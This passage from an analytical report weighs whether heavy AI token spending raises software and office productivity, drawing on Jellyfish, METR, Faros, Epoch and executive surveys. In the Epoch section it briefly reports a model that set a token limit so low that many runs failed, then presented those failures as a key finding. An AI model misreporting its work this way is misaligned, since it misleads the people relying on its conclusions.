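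Repricing also gives a rough idea of how common idle agents were. At 81 cents per million tokens, an agent running nonstop for 30 days at Erdil's rate would cost about $2,400. Only about 1% of the users in Jellyfish's data spent that much in May, so outside the companies in the news, few engineers can have left a frontier model running around the clock. An idle agent could have cost less on a cheaper model, and would have cost less if it ran only at night.

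## Work records: how much more software heavy token users produced

At about a dollar per million tokens, most engineers' AI use costs so little that a small amount of extra work would pay for it. Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) matched token use with merged pull requests for 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. The 20% of developers who spent the least used about $3 of tokens in the quarter and merged an average of 11 pull requests, while the 20% who spent the most used $1,822 and merged 23.

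### The cost of an extra pull request

Jellyfish put the cost per merged pull request at 28 cents in the lowest group and $89.32 in the highest. A 300-fold rise looks like terrible value, but the cost in the lowest group is tiny because those developers hardly used AI, not because they used it well. A company deciding whether to pay for heavy use needs to know what each extra pull request costs:

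($1,822 − $3) / (23 − 11) = $1,819 / 12 ≈ $152

This is higher than $89.32 because an average divides the bill by all 23 pull requests, and the lightest users merged 11 with almost no tokens. Both figures use Anthropic's list prices, so a company with a discount would have paid less.

If a developer costs an employer $50,000 a quarter, the extra $1,819 in token spending adds 3.6%. If the tokens caused the extra output, the company got about twice as many pull requests for that money, and the full cost of each one, labor included, fell from $4,546 to $2,253. The spending can therefore be well worth it for the company even when returns per token fall steeply. If each pull request is worth the $4,546 that the company was already paying, the tokens would need to have caused less than half of one of the 12 extra pull requests to cover the added spending.

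In WorkOS's *Nicholas Arcolano on why 10x the tokens buys only 2x the output* (2026), Jellyfish's head of research similarly argued that finance chiefs compare token costs with the price of other developer tools when they should compare them with pay. Even the heaviest 2% of users in Jellyfish's data spend only a couple of hundred dollars a week. About 0.5% spend as much on tokens as they earn.

The title of that interview repeats a slip in Jellyfish's own summary, which treats tokens per pull request as total tokens. Among about 7,500 developers, weekly merged pull requests rose from 0.77 for the lightest users to 2.15 for the heaviest. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, and the heaviest tenth used about 69 million. Jellyfish described this as nearly ten times more tokens for about twice the throughput, but someone who uses ten times as many tokens on each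 pull request and merges twice as many uses about 20 times as many tokens in total.

A later Jellyfish comparison, covering Cursor users at 324 companies, looked worse for heavy users. Merged pull requests per user rose sharply with token use among the lightest users, then hardly changed until a slight rise in the heaviest fifth. Jellyfish concluded that returns diminish after about 2 million tokens per user per month, far below the 51 million used by the median developer in the first study. Either the Cursor data cover much lighter use or Jellyfish counted tokens differently, so this comparison is weak evidence about people competing to use the most tokens.

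Jellyfish then calculated how much revenue a pull request must bring in to justify heavy use. It subtracted the token cost of a pull request from an assumed revenue and multiplied the result by the number of pull requests per user. The lightest users created the most net value if a pull request earned less than $37, and the heaviest did if it earned more than about $69. At $15, the heaviest users' tokens cost more than their pull requests earned. The Cursor equivalent of the $152 is $69, because at that value the revenue from the extra pull requests just covers the extra tokens.

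Jellyfish assumed these revenue levels rather than measuring them, and the revenue from a security fix or an internal tool would be hard to determine. But $69 is far less than a pull request has to earn to cover the cost of labor. A developer who costs $50,000 a quarter and merges 23 pull requests has to earn the company more than $2,000 from each one. A company whose pull requests brought in only $69 each would lose money on its engineers with or without AI.

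### Whether the tokens caused the extra output

Jellyfish's August figures again showed output leveling off among the heaviest users. The company said the relationship between token use and output is correlational. The busiest developers may simply use more AI.

In its Cursor comparison, Jellyfish credits the first 0.7 million tokens per user with nearly eight merged pull requests, or almost 11 per million tokens. At the median developer's rate of 7 million tokens per pull request, 0.7 million tokens would produce a tenth of one. Different ways of counting tokens may explain part of the gap, but some of it probably comes from the many other differences between companies whose developers barely use Cursor and the rest.

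Comparing people with themselves removes some of these differences. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, for 43 weeks in 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks with one another and adjusted for time spent in coding programs and browsers, since a busy week can raise both AI use and output. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks with 1 to 41 Copilot interactions than in weeks with none. The increase was 39% in weeks with 42 to 164 interactions and 41% in weeks with 165 or more.

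Heilman and colleagues also checked whether engineers were simply working more in the weeks when they used the coding tool more. Use of Copilot in programs such as Word and Teams barely predicted pull requests, and an engineer's use of the coding tool went with a rise of only 1% to 2% in teammates' output. These checks make a real benefit more likely, though engineers may still have used the tool most in weeks when the work suited it. The difference in output between moderate and high use was tiny, which weakens the case for tokenmaxxing. But the study left out Copilot's command-line agent and ended before the surge of 2026.

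Agarwal and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with tokens at JetBrains in the summer of 2026. Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual, which implies 35% more commits for ten times the tokens. When the researchers compared different engineers instead, those who used ten times the tokens made 30% more commits. Jellyfish's highest fifth spent 607 times as much as its lowest and produced 2.1 times the output, which also works out to 30% more output for each tenfold increase in spending. Comparing an engineer's own weeks gives a similar result to comparing different engineers, so differences between engineers can't fully explain the weak relationship between tokens and output.

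If the 10% were causal, doubling an engineer's token bill would pay for itself as long as the current bill was less than a tenth of the value of the engineer's work. For an engineer whose work is worth $15,000 a month, the limit is $1,500. The average Jellyfish user's bill in May was $248, well below that limit, and the 99th-percentile user's was $2,452, above it.

Agarwal and colleagues' estimate ranges from 2% to 25%, so the limit could be anywhere from $300 to $3,750. Among the lightest users, weekly tokens and commits were almost unrelated, so the rule may overstate what they would gain. Engineers at JetBrains chose how much AI to use, so a company that told its engineers to use twice as much might see a smaller gain.

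### A company that set a target for output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company put no limit on tokens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

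He and colleagues found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and rose further as they gained experience, but it hardly changed when the target was announced. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised output by 46% at April's level of use. Without AI, the developers would have opened about 30 pull requests each instead of 44, so $856 bought 14 extra, at $61 each. But two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% result could be due to chance. At 14%, each extra pull request would have cost $156.

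| Comparison | Token cost of each extra pull request |
|---|---|
| Jellyfish, highest fifth and lowest fifth | $152 |
| Jellyfish, Cursor users, heaviest fifth and middle fifth | $69 |
| He and colleagues, if AI raised output by 46% | $61 |
| He and colleagues, if AI raised output by 14% | $156 |

If a developer costs $50,000 per quarter, an ordinary pull request at this company costs $430 to $550 in labor, much more than even the highest token cost in the table. He and colleagues consider their result closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was keen on AI and had a lot of new code. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. The increase in older projects was 12%, which could be due to chance.

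### From code to finished software

The number of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the work, because a pull request can be a one-line correction or a new product, and some valuable work never becomes one. Developers at He and colleagues' company opened 44 a month, while the heaviest fifth of token users in Jellyfish's data merged fewer than eight, but this doesn't mean the first group's work was worth five times as much.

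Agarwal and colleagues estimated how many tokens engineers used on work that leaves no trace in the code. Weeks when an engineer used AI heavily but made no commits accounted for 3% of all tokens. For an upper bound, the researchers estimated how many tokens each engineer would have used in a week without commits, which came to about two fifths of the total. That is half the 80% of tokens that Sivulka says do nothing, and much of it may have been useful. In 89% of survey responses about coding agents, technical staff said they had used them that week for something besides coding, such as analysis, research or planning. However, tokens that did lead to commits may have been used inefficiently.

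Cost per pull request has the same weakness, because it counts a prototype that prevented a bad decision only as an expense. Jellyfish's possible reasons for diminishing returns include throwaway prototypes, usage targets and the difficulty of coordinating many agents. The ratio can also change when engineers switch models. Agarwal and colleagues found that engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used a newly released model.

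*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the extra code beyond the writing stage. It examines more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

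| Measure of output | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of a program that its developers publish for people to use, so it is the closest of these to a finished product. Most of the extra code evidently didn't lead to more releases. The study relies mainly on public projects, so its findings may not apply to software that companies build for themselves.

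Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating code and human effort as complements, which means that having more of one is of little use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If code (c) and human effort (h) have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the formula for one stage of the work is

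output = (½ × c^−3 + ½ × h^−3)^(−1/3)

When c and h are both 1, output is 1. If developers produce twice as much code but do no more reviewing and testing, output rises to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and no amount of code will raise it further. An engineer who has reached this limit adds almost no output by spending more tokens on writing code, however good the code is. Tokens that speed up reviewing and testing could add much more.

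Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, with sharp increases in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces they studied. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. Arcolano described the same problem inside companies. "We see people struggling with 2x," he told WorkOS, adding that they wouldn't know what to do with ten times the capacity.

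### Review queues

At He and colleagues' company, the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company labeled as written by AI took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author.

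*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a somewhat different pattern in open-source projects, where pull requests written by agents merged faster on average than those written by people. The difference was small, and it was statistically significant for only two of the five agents. It may exist because developers give agents simpler jobs, which need less review, but pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than those from people.

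Reviewers have also become more willing to accept agents' work. Jellyfish found that in the first three months of 2026, companies merged a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of those written without AI, but the gap had closed by mid-year. It attributes the change to better models and more experienced users. A higher merge rate could also mean reviewers were checking less carefully. According to Gergely Orosz, the share of Cursor users who let an agent commit code without checking it themselves rose from 10% to about 40% in a month, though a colleague may still have reviewed that code later.

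Few companies rely on AI to review code as much as the one He and colleagues studied. In August, the median company in Jellyfish's data merged 0.7% of its pull requests with AI as the only reviewer, and the leading adopters merged 3.5% or more that way.

Time spent checking AI output doesn't appear on the token bill. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* describes engineers who save time writing code and then spend it auditing the result, while authors pass much of the work on to reviewers. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of respondents said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had generated, and they estimated that this took an average of 1.6 hours a week. That is 4% of a 40-hour week, or $2,000 a quarter for a developer who costs $50,000 a quarter, which is more than Jellyfish's heaviest fifth spent on tokens. The hours are self-reported, and the material included documents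 as well as code, but a company that looks only at its token bill could easily miss half the cost.

### Bugs and rewritten code

The most alarming figures on quality come from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption. In the high-adoption quarters, developers completed 34% more tasks and merged 16% more pull requests, but bugs per developer rose 54% and monthly incidents (failures in live systems) rose 58%. The median pull request spent more than five times as long in review, and teams merged 31% more pull requests without any review.

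Faros gives more prominence to incidents per pull request, which it says rose 243%. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If incidents rose 58% and merged pull requests rose 16%, incidents per pull request rose about 36%, assuming the number of developers stayed the same. A 243% rise would require merged pull requests to have fallen by more than half. Faros may have calculated the figures from different groups of teams, or a few extreme cases may have pulled up the average. Its bug figures are more consistent. With 16% more pull requests and 29% more bugs in each, bugs per developer would rise 50%, close to the 54% that Faros reports.

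Faros also found that the ratio of deleted to added lines of code rose 861%. Developers may be replacing bad AI code soon after accepting it, which would be waste. But they may also be clearing out old code that nobody had time to replace before, or improving newer code sooner than they used to. Faros acknowledges its data fit all three explanations, so the increase can't be counted as evidence of waste.

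Faros measured how many people used AI each week, not how many tokens they used, so its results don't separate tokenmaxxers from ordinary users. Teams' AI use generally grew over the two years, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed in that time. Faros reported only measures with a statistically significant relationship to AI use, which leaves out any that stayed the same. Like Jellyfish, it sells tools that measure engineering teams, and companies worried about hidden problems have more reason to buy them. Faros says results may differ at organizations that don't use its platform.

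He and colleagues, who had no product to sell, found less damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. But these measures miss many defects. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold at the April level of AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones.

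Code that runs correctly can also become harder to work with. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source projects that had adopted coding agents, some with context files, which tell an agent about a project's rules and conventions, and some without. Both groups made about 30% to 40% more commits after adoption. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, code complexity rose 53% without context files and 27% with them. The files may not explain the difference, because teams that write them may be more careful in general.

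In Jellyfish's data from 134,911 developers at 670 companies, each doubling of the effort put into context files was also associated with about 29% more merged pull requests per developer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no such advantage in the number of commits, and Jellyfish's result, like its token figures, does not establish cause and effect. A context file is still cheap to try, since rereading 2,000 tokens of instructions 50 times costs about 5 cents at the older Opus price.

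## Controlled tests of whether AI tools improve work

Heavy token users may merge more code simply because they are busier or more capable, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. If an AI tool is assigned at random, the people with and without it will on average be alike even in ways nobody has measured, such as skill, workload or enthusiasm for AI. Any later difference in their work that is too large to be chance must then come from the tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes such trials of coding assistants, AI scribes that write up doctors' notes, and other tools.

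### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, randomly allowed or barred AI for each job, rather than for each person, in its first trial of AI at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects they knew well. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They estimated how long each job would take with and without AI, and only then learned whether they could use AI for it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes this as the first independent randomized trial in the literature it covers.

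Defining the jobs in advance avoids a weakness of counting pull requests, because a developer gains nothing by splitting one job into three. METR measured the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Adjusted for difficulty, the tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a range of 2% to 39%.

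The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it but felt like 48. The developers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with how long the jobs took, so they could judge time in general but misjudged the effect of AI. The economists and machine-learning experts METR consulted misjudged it too, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. An engineer's sincere report that AI saves time is therefore weak evidence that it does.

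Screen recordings suggest that the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Their long experience also made them hard for the AI to help, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best.

This trial is weak evidence against tokenmaxxing because the developers used few tokens, and Becker and colleagues thought that using more on each job might have made the AI more reliable. Some developers said the experiment had led them to use AI more than they normally would, and AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the others, but the sample is too small for this to be more than a hint about heavy use.

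### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned against relying on them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
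| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates point to a gain from AI, though neither rules out a small loss. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. "I really like using AI!" one wrote when METR invited them back. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too.

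Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some jobs out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one job like that and nine others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but if the developer keeps that job out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR believes the problem affects only a minority of developers and jobs, so the real distortion should be smaller than in this example.

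Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then couldn't say how long the first job had taken. Time per job means little when an engineer is running a dozen agents at once.

The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore out of date, but METR has no reliable number to replace it. The later trial was also most likely to miss the most active AI users, who run up the largest bills. Their refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but not that it makes them faster, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

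### Larger trials and office work

Bigger trials have found gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a one-person software team, summarizes a randomized trial of coding assistants among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Productivity rose by an average of 26%, but most of the gain went to junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. This finding and METR's first result conflict less than they appear to, because METR had recruited only senior developers who knew their code well.

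*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used coding agents to build websites with people who wrote most of the code themselves. Afterwards, both groups answered questions about their code and tried to extend it. The people who used agents were more productive but understood their code less well, which would hurt an employer later, when somebody has to change it.

The most informative trial of office work is Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or no AI, paid $15 for acceptable work, and doubled the fee if an experienced professional graded it highly.

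People with AI worked faster and better. Their basic pay rose from 69 cents to $1.24 a minute, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. With bonuses, their pay rose from 73 cents to $1.79 a minute. These pay figures reflect speed and quality on short tasks and don't predict an employer's profit.

Most of the gain came from analysis and writing, where AI added $1.58 a minute. On tasks that involved several steps with other software, such as making a Gantt chart and emailing it, AI added 34 cents, a gain that could be due to chance. Merali's participants had only a chatbot with limited tools, so the result may understate how much agents, which are built for such tasks, would help.

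An AI tool that saves time on one task may not save time on the rest of the job. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes research on more than 7,000 office workers who had an AI assistant built into their software. Regular users spent 31% less time on email over six months, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. The average participant used the assistant in only 41% of the weeks.

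### How much checking AI output needs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

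Epoch then graded the results against the standard it sets for employees, where 100% means it could hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had handed it in.

Some of the mistakes were easy to see, such as a chart crammed with too much information, but others were harder to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

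*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's work in November, including the newer models named in its title. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch did not measure how long its staff would have needed to repair the output, and that time matters far more than the token bill. A developer who costs $50,000 a quarter costs about $96 an hour. Suppose a job would take the developer four hours by hand, at a cost of $385, and an agent attempts it for $3.64, the cost of the 50-step task in the earlier example. If the developer spends two hours checking and repairing the result, the company saves $189. It would still save $156 if the agent used ten times as many tokens. But if checking and repairing takes four and a half hours, the company loses money even if the tokens are free.

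The share of AI work that needs no correction is growing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A research group also holds original work to stricter standards than many office tasks require.

### More AI against less

Nearly all workplace trials compare working with AI to working without it. Tokenmaxxing concerns engineers who already have an agent and use it ten times as much. Most of a 26% gain from having AI may come from the first hundred dollars of tokens, so a company can't use that figure to judge whether the second thousand adds anything.

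Comparisons of better models with worse ones come closer, since a frontier model is one of the things a bigger budget buys. Merali's trial used random assignment to make this comparison. Each additional year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8%, or about two minutes of a 25-minute task. For an employee who costs $60 an hour, that saves $2, so the newer model is worth using if it adds less than $2 to the cost of the task. However, the graded quality of people's work stayed flat as the models improved, even though the models' unaided work got better. Merali concludes that people stop once their work reaches a certain standard.

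*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied developers who had to stop using Claude Fable 5 when a US export control directive cut off access for 19 days from 12 June. Most of them switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub, where Claude Code by default records which model helped with a code change, and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. Subtracting the second group's change from the first group's removes the effects of anything that affected both, such as a holiday.

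Fable's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%, but the share of pull requests merged within a week barely changed. It was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, with a range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher. The developers didn't slow down either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release and 5.0 during the suspension.

The merge rate was a poor test, though. These developers were already merging 93% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. A merge also showed mainly that the author was satisfied, because in a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

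Hua also looked at six occasions when developers moved to a newer Claude model. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with a range from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. For an engineer whose work is worth $15,000 a month, 2.4% is $360 and 10.2% is $1,530, and either could buy a lot of tokens. Hua found no sign of a large gain from better models but couldn't rule out one big enough to cover the cost, so the paper's title is too confident.

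### The trial that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned workers different token budgets, or compared workers who were ranked by token use with workers who weren't, though an employer could run both tests.

The trial would start with engineers who already spend more than $250 a month on tokens, because a cap at that level wouldn't affect anyone who spends less. For three months, half of them, chosen at random, would have a monthly cap of $250 and the other half a cap of $1,000. The higher cap costs up to $750 more per engineer each month, so for someone whose work is worth $15,000 a month, it pays for itself if it raises output by 5%. Nobody would have to give up AI, which removes most of METR's recruiting problem.

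A 5% gain is hard to detect. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

where σ is how much output varies from one engineer to another and δ is the gain the trial is looking for. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. If output varies by 40%, after allowing for each engineer's past record, the trial needs about 1,000 engineers in each group. More than half of the AI users in Jellyfish's data spent less than $100 a month, so an employer with a similar staff would need over 4,000 users to find 2,000 who qualify. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are big enough, but most companies aren't.

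A test would need only 64 engineers in each group to detect a 20% gain. That gain would justify spending an extra $3,000 a month per engineer, but few engineers choose to spend that much, and pressing them to would turn the budget into a usage target.

The lottery should draw whole teams, because when one engineer writes more code, colleagues have more to review. Drawing teams requires more people in the test. The lottery should also balance the groups by past spending. Agarwal and colleagues found that the same engineers at JetBrains remained the heaviest spenders from week to week, so the result could be distorted if a few of them landed in one group.

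Half the teams under each cap would see a token ranking, to separate the effect of tokens from the effect of being ranked. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment on agents without human workers, similarly varied an agent's token limit separately from whether the agent knew about the limit, and gave some agents an irrelevant sentence of the same length as a placebo. The employer's placebo could be an equally prominent page about something else. Another group could test Xu and colleagues' proposal to give employees a share of the value of verified results and penalize defective work.

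Senior engineers who don't know a team's budget should grade everything it finishes, since counting pull requests wouldn't be enough. Teams could list their planned jobs in advance, as METR's developers did, but the list might miss work that heavy users would never have planned. The employer should also subtract the hours colleagues spend on reviews and on fixing bugs over the following months. A company that already intends to cap AI spending could get much of this evidence cheaply by introducing the cap in a random half of its teams first.

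## Surveys and economic data on company-wide returns

Trials have found that AI makes individual workers faster at some tasks, but an employer profits only if those gains improve the company's results. *Why AI isn't showing up on your bottom line* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an executive at a public technology company with about a thousand engineers, nearly all of whom use Claude Code. The engineers write more code and submit more pull requests, but she doesn't see a proportional gain for the company, saying "one plus one plus one plus one equals one-and-a-half." Uber's chief operating officer voiced similar doubts the same month.

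### How saved hours get lost

An hour that AI saves benefits an employer only if the employee spends it on other work, the rest of the company can handle that work, and somebody wants the result. Suppose 100 employees each work 40 hours a week at a cost of $60 an hour, AI saves each of them eight hours a week, and the company loses half of the remaining saved hours at each of these three stages.

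| | Hours per week | Value at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves | 800 | $48,000 |
| Employees spend on other work | 400 | $24,000 |
| Gets past reviewers and approvals | 200 | $12,000 |
| Customers or colleagues want | 100 | $6,000 |

Every employee can truthfully report that AI saves a fifth of the working week, yet the company gains useful work equal to only 2.5% of its hours. At Jellyfish's mean of $248 per user per month, the tokens cost about $5,700 a week, nearly as much as the $6,000 that work is worth. If the company hired enough reviewers to clear the queue, the useful work would double to $12,000 and the token bill would stay the same. Software teams have run into this kind of queue.

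Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*, reports a case study by Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, of Ricoh, a digital services company that used AI for the routine work of processing insurance claims. Ricoh paid outside consultants about $500,000, then spent $200,000 a month on AI fees. Cappelli put the cost at three times that of doing the work by hand. Staff fell only from 44 to 39, and those job cuts alone couldn't cover the fees, since each of the five jobs would have had to cost $40,000 a month. The division's productivity eventually tripled, but that helps Ricoh only if it has many more claims to process.

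### What workers report

Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) surveyed 11,749 workers in 14 markets for its annual report on AI at work. The sample included managers and senior leaders, although Rogelberg describes all the respondents as frontline employees. BCG uses "frontline" for white-collar staff who manage nobody. Among frontline staff who use AI regularly, 42% said it saved them at least a full workday a week. Since 74% of frontline staff are regular users, about 31% of all frontline staff reported saving that much time.

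Two thirds of the regular frontline users said they got little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved. According to BCG's slides, 58% didn't put it into more strategic work, compared with 36% of leaders. This is the best survey evidence that saved hours go unused, but it probably overstates the loss, because an employer still benefits when an employee spends the extra day clearing an ordinary backlog, which isn't strategic work.

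The time savings are also workers' own estimates. Developers in METR's study thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so some of the saved workdays BCG reported may not be real. That would leave fewer missing hours to explain.

BCG also found that a clear strategy raised AI's measurable business impact by 25 percentage points, while better tools raised it by only about 5. But the survey asked workers, who rarely see company accounts, and companies with a clear strategy may be better run in other ways. BCG also has an interest in this result because it sells strategy advice. Still, the finding is consistent with the example, where fixing the review queue helped more than any number of extra tokens would have.

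### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their working paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published, asked how AI had changed sales per employee at the executive's own company over the past three years. Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. No effect at all was the answer of 89%. (Yotzov and colleagues wrote "over 80%" in the abstract of the February version, so press reports differ.)

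The researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29% over the three years. That works out to about 2.6% for each of the 11% of executives who reported any change, so most of them must have chosen the small gain. For the next three years, the executives surveyed expected an average gain of 1.4% overall and about 2.3% in the United States.

This paper provides little evidence about tokenmaxxing, though it is often cited against AI spending. Yotzov and colleagues collected their answers between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of the rise in token bills. They found that 69% of the companies used AI, but that use could be a robot or a tool for making images. In a representative sample of 6,000 companies, only about 60 would belong to the top 1% of AI spenders, which supply most of the AI companies' business revenue.

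Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 American finance chiefs about the same subject in two ways. First, they asked how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and worked out the productivity gain from those answers:

gain in revenue per worker ≈ change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

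If AI raised revenue by 1% and let the company shrink its staff by 0.5%, revenue per worker would rise by about 1.5%. The two methods gave very different results.

| Estimate of AI's effect on output or sales per worker | Past | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, direct question | +0.29% over three years | +1.4% over three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues, direct question | +1.8% in 2025 | +3.0% in 2026 |
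| Baslandze and colleagues, from revenue and employment | +0.6% in 2025 | +1.8% in 2026 |

Finance chiefs thus perceived a gain three times as large as their own answers about revenue implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue is probably delayed, because better products and quicker decisions take time to bring in money. They note that the gain executives perceived in 2025 is about the size of the revenue gain they expected for 2026. But the executives could also be mistaken about the gain, as METR's developers were, in which case the revenue would never arrive.

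The 0.6% is based on estimates by finance chiefs, who know how much revenue changed but have to guess how much of the change was due to AI. The median estimate for 2025 was zero by both methods. More than 40% of the companies hadn't invested in AI that year, and the median company planned to spend $35,000 on it in 2026, an amount that employees competing over tokens could use up in a few weeks.

Surveys from later in 2026 found the same gap between workers' gains and companies' gains. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% of organizations reported any effect on earnings, the same share as a year earlier (Blake, *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend*, 2026). The lack of change is more informative than the figure itself because AI spending grew so much during the year. However, the question covers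 any effect on earnings, so a company whose gain doubled would give the same answer both times. In November, executives told Peck that most companies still hadn't worked out what to do after giving their workers AI tools (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026).

The credit rating agency Moody's Ratings published a report in July that recommended a more disciplined approach to AI. "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI," its author, Vincent Gusdorf, told the AP (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, 2026). The last row of the example shows this loss. The article's opening remark that costs were outrunning productivity is the reporter's summary, not a Moody's finding, and Gusdorf gives no productivity figure.

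### Profits outside the technology industry

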